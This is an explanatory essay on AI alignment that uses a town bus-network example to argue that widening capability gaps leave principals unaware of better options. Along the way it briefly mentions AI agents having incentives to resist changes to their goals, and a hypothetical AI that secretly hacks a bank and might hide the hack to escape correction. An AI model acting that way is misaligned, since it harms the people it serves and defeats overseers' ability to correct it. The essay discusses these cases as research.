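# Why growing capability gaps multiply the better options a principal cannot imagine

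## Principals, AI systems and acceptable choices that are not the best

AI alignment research studies how to get AI systems to do what their principals want. A principal is the person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as a single user, a company or a town council. The term comes from economics, where a principal–agent problem arises whenever someone hands a task to another party with its own knowledge and aims, as shareholders do with a chief executive.

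Most worries about AI systems concern their aims, such as the worry that a system might deceive its principal or gather resources for its own purposes. But a principal can also lose out, less noticeably, when the system acts in good faith. It may slightly misread what the principal values and pick an option that the principal is glad to have but would have swapped at once for another, had anyone mentioned it.

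"Good faith" has a fairly settled meaning in this literature. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system aligned with H, its operator (his word for the principal), when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later used the more specific name intent alignment, for instance in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research. He compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not know that the employer minds the side effect, and still count as aligned. An assistant who buys apples because they think the employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Alignment in this sense describes only motives, so learning more makes the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

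Value alignment also requires the system's goals to match what is good by the principal's own values. The apple buyer is intent aligned but, where fruit is concerned, not value aligned. Christiano once used "the alignment problem" to mean building systems that share human values, before he moved to the narrower sense. A value error is a difference between what a system takes its principal to value and what the principal does value. An intent-aligned system can have many of these errors. Christiano conceded that his definition of intent alignment is imprecise, partly because "what H wants" is so hard to pin down.

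### Correction by feedback

Nobody seriously expects to build a system without value errors, so the usual hope is that the principal will correct them along the way. The system acts on its best guess about the principal's values. If the principal objects to something in the result, the system treats the objection as evidence and revises its guess before acting again. This works only if the system lets people correct it or switch it off, a property that researchers call corrigibility.

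Christiano set out the optimistic case in *Corrigibility* (2017), using the word broadly to include helping people notice mistakes, stay informed, clarify their preferences and keep control of their resources. He argued that a system can behave this way without an accurate picture of human values. A very rough picture is enough to predict that a person who presses the off button wants the machine off, or that people dislike being lied to. A system with only an approximate model of its principal's preferences can also predict that the principal would like the model to improve. A range of slightly wrong starting points therefore leads towards acceptable outcomes. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

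He contrasted this with a system that accepts correction only because it serves long-term values the system believes it shares with its principal. A slight divergence in values could turn the two into adversaries, since the system would have a reason to resist correction. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that many partly learned goals give an AI agent an incentive to avoid further changes to its goals, and describes a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts such changes without a loss of performance.

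Suppose that such methods work perfectly. The system then accepts every objection that its principal makes. The principal still has to make one.

### The bus network

A town of 40,000 people has a bus network that grew piecemeal over fifty years. The council asks an AI system to design a new one for the same yearly budget. The system reads the council's transport strategy and concludes that the town wants shorter journeys above all. That is nearly right, but after some thought the townspeople would find that they care more about the journeys they cannot make at all. The last bus leaves the centre at seven, so teenagers depend on lifts and people without cars stay at home in the evening. This is missing from the strategy because everyone accepts it as a fact of life.

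The system proposes plan A. It straightens the routes, drops a few stops that hardly anyone uses and runs the main lines every fifteen minutes. The average journey falls from 34 minutes to 26. The council approves the plan, passenger numbers go up, and some residents write in to say thank you.

The system also found plan B, in which the town, the hospital and the two secondary schools pool the vehicles and drivers that each leaves idle for half the day. Journeys get only three minutes shorter, but the buses run until midnight for the same money. No councillor has ever thought of pooling. The system scored plan B on journey time, ranked it well below plan A and left it out of the proposal.

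Plan A is an acceptable option, meaning one that the principal approves when shown it, whether or not a better one exists. The town's loss is an opportunity cost, the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one, measured by the principal's own values. If, for example, the town would on reflection score the old network 50, plan A 60 and plan B 85, the opportunity cost of plan A is 85 − 60 = 25. The council sees the gain of 10 over the old network but has no way of seeing the loss of 25 relative to plan B.

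The correction loop stalls here because plan A gives nobody anything to complain about. If the system had cut the route to the hospital, complaints would have reached the town hall within a week, and the next draft would have restored the route. The council's approval does not correct the value error either. Suppose the system is considering two guesses: that the town cares most about short journeys, and that it cares most about getting around in the evening. Under both guesses, the council should prefer plan A to the old network, since plan A shortens journeys and takes no evening service away. By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two guesses only to the extent that it is more likely under one than under the other. The council's approval is about equally likely under both, so the odds stay roughly unchanged. A choice between plan A and plan B would help the system tell which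 guess is right, but the council never gets to make that choice.

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano wrote that an aligned system should decide whether to ask its principal a question by weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it is of its current guess and how annoying the question would be. A system unsure which of the two guesses was right would probably ask about evening buses, and the town would get plan B. A system confident in the wrong guess would have little reason to ask, and Christiano acknowledged that a system can misjudge when a question is worth the interruption. Sending the council a shortlist is a better safeguard but still incomplete, because there may be thousands of workable networks and the system must rely on a guess about the town's values to choose which five to show.

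### The exchange between Dai and Christiano

Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) discusses a related problem. Christiano's research programme at the time involved breaking tasks into small pieces so that a human overseer could handle each one safely. Dai objected that people cannot introspect on much of what they know about being helpful. They apply this knowledge when they consider a whole request in context, so a system trained on fragments might never learn it. The system would then take instructions too literally and misjudge what its user cares about.

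In the comments, Dai gave the example of asking his AI to make him some money. It hacks undetectably into his bank, unaware that this is against his morals. Christiano called this a failure of competence rather than corrigibility. He thought developers could probably avoid it, and that it was not nearly severe enough to push the system out of the basin of acceptable behaviour. The case would be different if the system had hidden the hack to escape correction. Another commenter was less willing to call it a failure of competence. In his view, the system had formed an approximate model of the user's morals and optimised it so hard that it chose an action that scored well on the model but was bad in reality.

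That diagnosis also fits the bus network, in a much milder form, because plan A scores best on a proxy for what the town values. But the cases differ in a way that affects correction, since Dai objects once he finds out about the bank, while the council can learn everything about plan A and still approve of it.

Elsewhere in the same discussion, Christiano considered decisions whose importance an AI system fails to notice. His example was "mindcrime", which means running computer simulations that contain suffering minds. A system might not see that this matters morally, decide wrongly and destroy a great deal of value, without ever realising that it should have learned more first. Christiano did not consider this incorrigible. Dai asked whether it at least violated alignment and, if not, what to call it. Christiano said he would call it a mistake, or a moral error, and would place preventing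 such errors under the broader heading of AI safety.

Dai pressed Christiano on where to draw the line, since errors about values vary in severity and some must be so bad that no one would still describe the system as trying to do what its user wants. Dai suggested calling an AI X per cent aligned if, with infinite computing power, it would achieve X per cent of the greatest value physically feasible. This comes close to treating alignment as the absence of opportunity cost. Christiano rejected the measure because too many things unrelated to alignment affect how much value people end up with, such as whether someone accidentally blows up the world in a physics experiment.

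Christiano then listed several cases that he would not call alignment problems, and one of them is plan B on the largest possible scale. Suppose that people's values make it a moral imperative to develop as fast as possible, but the AI fails to notice the counterintuitive argument for this, develops too slowly, and loses half the potential value of the universe. Christiano excluded such cases because people will face them whether or not they build AI, and because solving them probably takes different techniques. This is a defensible way to divide up research, but it means that a system can be perfectly aligned in his sense and still forgo half the potential value.

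Another participant replied that, to be safe, a system should consult its user before any decision of this kind. Christiano thought this was mostly feasible. In his view, a system needs little philosophical skill to see that a binding agreement about all its future behaviour is a major decision, and it could identify most such decisions by checking for irreversibility and resource use. Checking for these would identify very little in the bus case, because leaving a plan out of a proposal uses no resources and the council could reverse the omission at any time if it knew about it.

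### Act-based agents

Christiano's strongest claim about tolerance for error is that what he called act-based agents are robust to gross errors. These agents follow their user's short-term preferences about what to do next, whereas a more traditional design would pursue some distant goal on the user's behalf. An act-based agent might take the action its user would most approve of, or the one its user would tell it to take. In *Act based agents*, he argued that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. He described the right interpretation of human preferences as surrounded by a massive crater of "good enough" behaviours, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating the answer. He argued that an agent that lands anywhere in this crater will eventually get to the right place.

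The argument is persuasive about disasters because practically any guess about human values that a system could seriously hold ranks killing the user at the bottom, so it hardly matters which guess is correct. The argument does less for missed improvements, where small differences between guesses matter. Plans A and B are both lawful, useful and popular, and a small shift in the weight given to evening travel decides which comes first. An agent in the crater will reliably avoid wrecking the bus service, but its position in the crater determines whether the town gets 60 or 85.

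Christiano expected the good-enough behaviours to converge in the long run, and perhaps they do. Somebody on the council may think of pooling vehicles in ten years' time, but by then the town will have gone ten more years without evening buses. Convergence also depends heavily on the user because, as Christiano noted, act-based agents have only as much foresight as the people they serve. He thought this partly explained their robustness. If people cannot understand how an action helps them, the agent does not take it, which rules out many catastrophes but also any improvement that people cannot follow. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a sympathetic reassessment of act-based agents, names the same constraint as one of the idea's two main unsolved difficulties. An AI that is supposed to invent futuristic nanotechnology will consider plans in terms that its supervisor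 has never heard of, so the supervisor cannot judge them.

Christiano's remedy was to keep users wise enough to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, which he thought less demanding than it sounds. Users could take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds, and they could delegate to people they trust or get help from other AI systems, though how far such help reaches is a separate question. He meant this arrangement to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote. The robustness of act-based agents therefore depends on a small capability gap, meaning that the system can find and judge only slightly more than its principal can with the tools at hand.

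The claim is that as the capability gap between a principal and an AI system widens, there are more options that the principal would prefer but cannot think of. Even a well-meaning system with a slight value error would then have more ways to pass over something better without anyone noticing. The objection is that most tasks leave little room to improve on what people already achieve, so even if there are many such options, few would be much better than the one the principal got.

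## What it means for an option to lie beyond a principal's imagination

The council in the bus example never thought of pooling vehicles, but a councillor could have got the idea by noticing the school buses standing idle at noon or hearing of a neighbouring town that shares its fleet. Other options are harder to imagine. How hard an option is to imagine determines whether a system can still learn anything from the principal's reactions, so it helps to distinguish three levels of difficulty.

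An overlooked option, such as Plan B, is one the principal could have thought of but did not. An uninventable option is one the principal could not have produced but would recognise as good when shown. Suppose the system searches millions of timetables and finds one in which every bus meets a train within four minutes, with no extra vehicles. No councillor could find it by hand, but a clerk could check it in an afternoon. An unrecognisable option is one the principal would pass over even after seeing the whole plan.

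The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, illustrates this last grade with an eleventh-century householder who wants a cooler house. The householder would understand a proposal to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would look like nonsense, because the householder does not know the physics that makes it work. The air conditioner is still an unseen better option by the householder's own values, because it cools the house better than river water, even though the householder would turn it down.

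Feedback on overlooked and uninventable options is still useful once somebody presents them, as it would be if the council could choose between plans A and B. But a principal's reaction to an unrecognisable option can mislead. If a system shows the householder the sketch and the householder refuses, the system might conclude that the householder does not mind the heat, when they 
refused because they misunderstood what the machine does.

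Yudkowsky's example assumes that nobody runs the air conditioner or explains how it works. Five minutes in front of a working machine would win most householders over. An option's grade therefore depends on what counts as "showing" it, and some options are much easier to demonstrate than others. A pension reform that pays off in thirty years cannot be shown working until then. An act-based agent could not even build the air conditioner first and ask afterwards, because the householder would not approve of building it.

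### Cognitive uncontainability and Vingean unpredictability

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and so cannot say with any precision what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain and on the people. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game but not outside it, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock the pieces over. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can also use facts that people lack to build strategies they would not recognise in advance as successful.

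Vingean unpredictability is the narrower idea of being unable to predict the exact move of a smarter agent. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence and got a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making them.

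Someone who knows every available move may still be unable to predict which one an agent will choose. A beginner can list White's twenty legal opening moves without knowing which one Deep Blue will play. Yudkowsky points out that a program less competent than people overall may still surprise them if it searches a part of the space that people handle badly, and he thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing strange things fit this description. A fairly crude scheduling program with access to the schools' vehicle logs might find the pooling option before any transport planner did. A system therefore doesn't need to be more capable than people overall to find options they haven't seen, although a system that is will probably find more of them. By contrast, even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't surprise a person who knows the game, as long as all it can do is place its marks.

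A person can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why by comparing the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects different results from the game. If Deep Blue plays a move that seemed unlikely, its opponent should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue has probably found an advantage. The opponent should expect to win sooner if the same move comes from RandomBlue.

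This gives a principal some reason to welcome a surprising proposal from a capable system that is on the principal's side. But the inference depends on knowing the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win. The council believes its system is trying to give the town the best bus service, but the system is trying to shorten journeys, so the council's forecast of the outcome is slightly wrong. A principal also cannot be surprised by a plan that the system leaves out of its proposal.

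### How options come to mind

Even very able people consider few of the options open to them. Adriaan de Groot measured this in chess between 1938 and 1943. He gave players, including grandmasters and two world champions, an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as they would in a tournament. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) reports that in the position he used most, which had 56 legal moves, 19 players thought for about a quarter of an hour each and examined 4.8 different moves on average. Across all his positions, players returned almost four times per session to moves they had already examined, so a good deal of their thinking went into re-examining a short list.

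Strong chess players found better moves without considering more of them. De Groot compared five grandmasters with five experts, the rank below master, and found little in the visible structure of their thinking to explain the difference in results. Yet most of the grandmasters took the opportunity in the position, while all five experts missed it. He concluded that masters see almost at once where to look. Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* with 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels. Masters examined 3.2 first moves on average, experts 4.8, and class A players, who rank just below experts, 6.5. Only the difference between masters and class A players was statistically reliable, and Gobet used a single position. The counts may also omit moves that players dismissed too quickly to mention while thinking aloud.

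The number of options a principal considers is therefore a poor guide to its ability. A master leaves about fifty legal moves unexamined and usually loses nothing, because nearly all of them are bad. Unseen options matter only if some of them are better than the one chosen. About two thirds of the players in Gobet's experiment, and about the same share in de Groot's, failed to choose the winning move, but we can't tell from these results how many never thought of it and how many examined it and misjudged it.

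Outside chess, people seem to filter their options in a similar way. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely and generally valuable. They proposed that the mind favours actions that are useful in many situations, probably because this helps people make decisions.

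Members of the same group tested the idea directly. *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues) reports nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. In one experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had thirty seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the situation.

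People typically reported considering two to four foods. Of the foods that came to mind, 66 per cent scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13 per cent below it. For suitability that evening, 49 per cent scored above the midpoint and 33 per cent below. General liking predicted whether a food came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did. Morris and colleagues infer that the mind first picks out a few candidates using a stored average of how well each option has gone in the past, then chooses among them by deliberating about the particular situation.

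A simulation shows why a sensible agent might evaluate only a few of its options. The agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in the current situation takes one unit, and carrying it out takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action finds the best one but has time to act only once. An agent that acts on habit alone, relying on stored averages of how good each action has been, acts 41 times, often badly. An agent that evaluates ten candidates each time uses 35 units per choice and can act 29 times. Unless the stored averages matched the current situation perfectly, the agent did best by considering between 2 and 12 options, depending on how close the match was.

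In unusual situations, this arrangement may mean that the best option is never considered. Morris and colleagues chose the dental surgery because it makes a person's usual favourites differ from what suits the evening, and on most evenings the two would largely coincide. The experiment also relied on people remembering what they had thought of. Still, the pattern is easy to recognise in councillors reviewing a bus network, who think of routes, stops and fares because those were the useful things to change in every earlier review.

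People miss useful options even when they have good reason to look for them. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* cites an experiment by Gettys and colleagues in which individual students produced only about half of the useful actions for a realistic problem. A familiar idea can also keep people from seeing a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Bilalic and McLeod (2014) describe eye-movement recordings of highly skilled chess players in which the effect kept players from noticing details that could have led them to a more effective solution. A council with plan A in front of it may be in a similar position. These experiments concern options that people could have found or at least understood, so they provide evidence about overlooked options but little about the other two grades.

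### Unawareness in economics

Economists formally define a person as unaware of something when it has no place in that person's model of the situation. This is different from thinking it unlikely, because a person must have a possibility in mind to give it any probability, even zero. A principal comparing its options can therefore consider one it thinks hopeless, but not one it is unaware of.

Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, apply the idea to a buyer who is less experienced than the supplier, such as a government procuring a novel weapon system. The buyer may be unable to conceive of everything that affects the supplier's costs. In the model, the supplier's cost is one of a set of possible types, Θ, but the buyer is aware of only a subset, Θ_P. The buyer's initial beliefs concern only Θ_P, so the contracts it offers may not suit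 any supplier whose costs lie outside that subset.

Becoming aware of a new possibility also changes beliefs differently from ordinary learning. Suppose the council thinks the best plan will involve either straighter routes (60 per cent likely) or more frequent buses (40 per cent). Then somebody mentions pooling, and the council gives it a 50 per cent chance. Under a rule called reverse Bayesianism, the two older possibilities shrink to 30 and 20 per cent, keeping their ratio of three to two. Bayes' rule alone could not produce this change, because it reweights possibilities already in the model, and pooling was not among them. Francetich and Schipper use reverse Bayesianism for possibilities that the buyer cannot rule out on other grounds, since a supplier's decision to speak up may itself be informative.

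A person may also suspect that their model leaves something out without knowing what. Economists call this awareness of unawareness. A councillor has it when she says "there must be plans that none of us has thought of." She cannot put plan B on the agenda, but she can argue for a shorter contract or a second opinion. In Francetich and Schipper's model, whether a better-informed agent would volunteer the missing possibility depends on what the agent stands to gain.

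An option can remain unrecognisable even after the principal becomes aware of it. Once the eleventh-century householder has seen the sketch, his model includes the air conditioner, probably as a curious metal box, but he is still unaware of the physical facts that explain how the box cools a room. When an option is unrecognisable, the principal usually lacks knowledge about the world, so adding the option to a shortlist would not help.

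### Whether some things are inconceivable to humans

The householder could in principle have learned the physics, but the physicist David Wolpert (2022) argues in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* that other things may be permanently beyond human thought. Part of his case is that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given people little more intelligence than they needed to survive as hunter-gatherers. Tools and culture have since greatly extended human abilities, but Wolpert doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability, or ever could.

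Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. No other species has ever been able to fully understand physical reality, so humans probably can't either. He admits that the argument is crude. It uses Laplace's law of succession, by which, after n cases without an exception, the chance that the next case is an exception is 1/(n + 2). With a billion species, that is about one in a billion. But the law treats the next case as like the others, and humans are the only known species to have developed anything like modern science, as Wolpert himself argues, so the figure should not carry much weight.

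Wolpert's more interesting argument comes from the theory of computation. Mathematicians can define an endless hierarchy of machines, each with access to an "oracle", a device that instantly answers questions the machines below cannot settle. However people augment their minds, there will be machines higher in the hierarchy that can solve problems they cannot. Wolpert also finds it suspicious that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, like human language. Reality may have this form, or it may be the only form in which people can think.

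A good reply to the argument from oracles is that today's AI systems run on ordinary chips and have no oracle. They can compute only what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute, and a person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could compute all of that too. Any plan these systems produce is also a finite string of symbols, which people can write down and work through.

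But no principal has unlimited time. Checking a billion steps at one a second, without sleep, would take more than thirty years, and a person who had checked them all might still not know why the plan was good. Some of the ladders that Wolpert describes concern problems that are solvable in principle but not in practice. An option can thus be unrecognisable in practice without being inconceivable, so the concern about unseen better options does not depend on Wolpert's stronger claim.

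### Institutions and principals with AI tools

The grades are easiest to apply to a single person, but many principals are institutions. De Groot's 19 players examined an average of 4.8 moves each and 22 different moves between them, so an institution that gathered all its members' ideas could consider several times as many options as a typical member. The number of options grows more slowly than the number of members, because people with similar training tend to think of the same things. The players' lists add up to about 91 entries, so each of the 22 moves appeared on about four lists on average.

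An institution also has to gather its employees' ideas. A mechanic at the depot may have known for years that the school buses stand idle, but nobody asked her. It seems best to define an institution's considered set as the options that reach the people who decide. By that definition, Plan B is overlooked even though an employee has thought of it. An institution can, however, delegate recognition. Few councillors can read a structural survey, but the council can still recognise a sound bridge design if it employs an engineer and believes her. An option is unrecognisable to an institution only if nobody whose judgement it accepts could vouch for it.

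The principal's values are harder to define when the principal is an institution, because its members disagree. If half the council would prefer plan A and half plan B, "the principal's own values" can only mean the ranking that the council's procedures would produce, such as a vote after a proper debate. For some pairs of options, the result might depend on who chaired the meeting, in which case neither option is better by the principal's own values.

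A principal's own AI tools can change which grade an option falls in. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits its claim about predicting a superhuman chess program to people working "without machine aid", and a player with an equally strong program can predict its moves much better. A council with its own timetabling software could have produced the timetable that meets every train, so if it never ran the software, it merely overlooked that option. A town with good software therefore faces a smaller capability gap than one with a map and a calculator.

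It is harder to say whether a tool can make an option recognisable. Suppose the council's software rates a plan as excellent and no councillor can follow the reasoning behind the rating. The council is then like an eleventh-century householder whose trusted adviser says that the metal box will work. If the adviser has often been right about things the householder could check, accepting the advice is reasonable, and the option counts as recognised by delegation, as with the engineer. But if the software's good record is on bus timetables, that record is only weak evidence that its rating of a pension reform is correct.

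Tools also help more with facts than with values. The council's software could confirm that plan B is feasible and would keep the buses running until midnight. But if it also relied on the transport strategy to learn what the town wants, it would rank plan B below plan A for the same reason the first system did. With two systems recommending plan A, the council would feel surer of a choice that still leaves the town without evening buses.

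## Why a wider search produces more unseen better options

The town in the bus example went without evening buses because one good plan never reached the council. According to the claim about capability gaps, a more capable system would pass over many such plans. The argument has five premises, although the last two are really conclusions from the others:

1. A more capable AI system can find and carry out more options than a less capable one.
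2. The set of options that its principal considers grows more slowly.
3. By the principal's own values, some of the added options are better than the one the principal gets.
4. Unseen better options therefore multiply as the capability gap widens.
5. Settling for an acceptable option therefore costs the principal more.

A more capable system does not necessarily find more options. De Groot's grandmasters found better moves than his experts without considering more moves, and an AI system might likewise improve by judging the same options better. The capability gap would then widen while the set of options stayed the same.

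The bigger problem is that more unseen better options don't necessarily mean a higher opportunity cost. A town can run only one bus network, so the opportunity cost depends only on the best option available. Suppose the system finds 1,000 variants of plan A in which a few buses leave a minute earlier or later, and the town would score each of them between 60 and 61. The council now has 1,000 unseen better options, but the town loses at most one point by missing all of them, compared with 25 points by missing plan B. A longer list matters only if it makes a very good option more likely. How much more likely depends on how the values of the options are spread, and a simple model shows how large the difference can be.

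### Counting the better options

Suppose each option's value, by the principal's own standards, is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The principal considers n options, and the system finds N, including those n. The principal ends up with the best of its own n, or something equally good. The model does not include the size of the system's value error, which determines how much of the possible loss the principal suffers.

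Now put one newly found option next to the n that the principal considered. There are n + 1 options, all drawn in the same way, so each is equally likely to be the best of them. The new option therefore beats everything the principal thought of with probability 1/(n + 1), a result that *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) derives for any continuous distribution. The system has found N − n such options. Expected values add up even when the events are related, so the expected number of unseen better options is

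(N − n)/(n + 1).

If a principal considers ten options and the system finds 1,000, the expected number of unseen better options is 990/11 = 90, and it rises to about 90,900 if the system finds a million. These figures don't depend on how much the options differ in value.

These figures are averages. With a million options, half of all principals would have fewer than about 67,000 unseen better ones, while roughly one in ten would have more than 200,000 because their own ten happened to be poor. The economist Charles Jones proves a more general result in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). The chance that the next draw beats the best so far, multiplied by the number of draws already made, approaches an exponential distribution with a mean of one. His proof assumes very little beyond continuity and covers distributions with or without an upper limit.

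A more capable system creates more unseen better options only to the extent that its principal fails to keep pace. In the formula, the expected count is close to N/n when both numbers are large, so it rises substantially only if the option set grows by a larger factor than the considered set. If the system goes from 1,000 plans to 10,000 and better tools let the council consider 100 instead of ten, the expected count rises only from 90 to 98. If the council still considers ten, it rises to 908.

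Most of these options do not improve on the best one already found. By the same symmetry, the second option has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. *Approximately Optimal Spatial Design* (2020), a statistics paper, adds up these fractions to get about seven records, or new bests, in a sequence of 1,000 draws. Extending the search from 1,000 options to a million produces about seven more on average. In that extension, the system finds about 90,800 more plans that beat the council's, but nearly all of them are worse than a plan it already has.

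### How much better the best one is

The size of the loss, unlike the count, depends heavily on the distribution. Three examples cover the main possibilities.

In a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely. Ten random points divide the range into eleven gaps of equal average length, so the highest point lies on average at 10/11, or about 0.909. In a standard normal distribution, the bell curve, most values lie close to zero and high values quickly become rare. In a Pareto distribution, high values become rare much more slowly. With a minimum of 1 and a shape parameter of 2, the chance that an option is worth more than x is 1/x², so one option in a hundred is worth more than 10 and one in ten thousand is worth more than 100.

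The table gives the average value of the best option for each distribution. The opportunity cost is the difference between the best of N and the best of the principal's ten.

| Distribution of values | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 | Cost when N = 1,000 | Cost when N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.999 | just under 1 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| Standard normal | 1.54 | 3.24 | 4.86 | 1.70 | 3.32 |
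| Pareto, shape 2, minimum 1 | about 5.7 | 56 | 1,772 | about 50 | about 1,767 |

The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are useful. The number of unseen better options rises about a thousandfold between the last two columns under all three distributions. The principal's loss rises by about 1 per cent under the uniform distribution, roughly doubles under the normal, and becomes 35 times as large under the Pareto. The same increase in unseen better options can therefore make almost no difference to the principal or add greatly to the loss.

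Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, give a quick way to see where such numbers come from. The best of N draws typically lies near the value that only about one draw in N exceeds. For the uniform distribution this is 1 − 1/N, which has almost nowhere left to go after a few hundred draws. For the normal distribution it is roughly √(2 ln N), which grows extremely slowly, and the approximation still overshoots somewhat at a million. For the Pareto distribution in the table it is √N, so a hundred times as many options makes the best one ten times as good. (The averages in the table are higher than √N because an occasional enormous value pulls them up.)

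These examples represent the three types of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. As *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) explains, the largest value in a big sample can follow only three shapes once it has been suitably rescaled, and the upper end of the original distribution determines which. The Weibull type covers values with an upper limit, such as the uniform distribution. The Gumbel type includes the normal and other distributions without a limit whose upper tails thin out faster than any power of x. The Fréchet type covers tails that fall off like a power of x, as the Pareto does. (The ordinary Weibull distribution, confusingly, has no upper limit and belongs to the Gumbel type.)

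A task with a low ceiling belongs to the Weibull type. Once the principal's own best option is close to the ceiling, the system can find thousands of better options, but none of them will be much better.

But a ceiling keeps the principal's opportunity cost small only if ordinary options come near it. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the chance of landing within a distance g of the ceiling is g¹⁰, only about one option in a thousand exceeds 0.5. The best of ten averages 0.25, the best of 1,000 averages 0.52 and the best of a million averages 0.76. A principal with ten options therefore forgoes about half of the task's maximum value when the system finds a million, even though this is still a Weibull case with the same ceiling as in the table.

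The distribution also has to describe what the options are worth to the principal, which may differ from the profit they bring. Suppose that profits follow the Pareto distribution in the table but that the principal cares equally about each doubling of profit, so that going from 1 to 2 matters as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Taking logarithms turns the Pareto distribution into an exponential one, which is of the Gumbel type. The loss then rises from 3.3 doublings to 8.3 as N goes from 1,000 to a million, a factor of 2.5 instead of 35. The number of unseen better options stays the same because it depends only on how the principal ranks the options, which has not changed. The size of the loss also depends on how much the principal values each option.

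The distributions also differ in how many of the unseen better options a principal would regret missing. Suppose the best of ten options is worth 5.7 under the Pareto distribution. Half of the options that beat it are worth less than about 8, but the best of a million is worth 1,772 on average and the second best half that, so nearly all of the loss comes from missing one or two plans. Under the uniform distribution, any of about 1,000 plans out of a million would bring the principal within a thousandth of the maximum value.

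### Combining old ideas

Most options are combinations of parts, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system can therefore consider a thousand times as many options without having a thousand times as many ideas. If a bus plan can include or leave out each of ten changes, such as a new interchange or a shared depot, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans. With twenty changes, there are 1,048,576. A councillor who can keep three changes in mind can compare eight plans.

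Economists have used this arithmetic to explain where new technology comes from. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new varieties by crossing existing plants. Each successful combination can then be combined with others. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the economics of innovation, works through an example that begins with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of the pairs are good, they yield 49 new ideas, and the resulting 149 ideas form another 6,076 untried pairs. The number of untried pairs grows slowly for a few rounds, then reaches about 1.6 million in the fifth round and about 153 million in the sixth.

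By then, nobody can afford to test every pair. If one test cost a million dollars, the entire 2020 output of the United States would pay for 21 million tests. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process an abundance of potential ideas into usable form. In the sampling model, N should therefore count the options a system can find and assess, which may be a tiny fraction of those that exist.

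Jones asked what happens to the best idea as the number of combinations grows. Samuel Kortum had earlier modeled each new idea as a draw from a distribution, with the economy using the best one found so far. Kortum needed a Pareto tail and an exponentially growing number of draws to get steady exponential growth. Jones found the Pareto assumption uncomfortably strong. He showed that a thin tail is enough if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, because the number of possible recipes then grows far faster.

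Searching more widely normally yields little when tails are thin, because each further gain requires a larger multiple of the previous search. Under the standard normal distribution, about one draw in 6 exceeds 1, one in 44 exceeds 2, one in 740 exceeds 3, one in 32,000 exceeds 4 and one in 3.5 million exceeds 5. Going from 1 to 2 therefore takes about seven times as much search, and going from 4 to 5 about 110 times as much. If the number of options doubles every year, the best one improves by a little less each time. Gains hold up slightly better under the exponential distribution, where every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69 when the average option is worth 1. In both cases, exponential growth in the search produces at most linear growth in the value of the best option. Under the Pareto distribution in the table, a fourfold search doubles that value however high it already is,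 so exponential growth in the search produces exponential gains.

Thin tails look less reassuring when we measure a system by how many ingredients it can combine, because each extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes. The value of the best recipe grows in proportion to the number of ingredients if values are exponential, and to its square root if they are normal. Suppose one system can fully exploit ten changes to a bus network and a later one can exploit twenty. In the normal case, the council's opportunity cost roughly doubles, from 1.70 to 3.32, which is a large increase for ten more ingredients even though it is modest relative to the thousandfold increase in plans.

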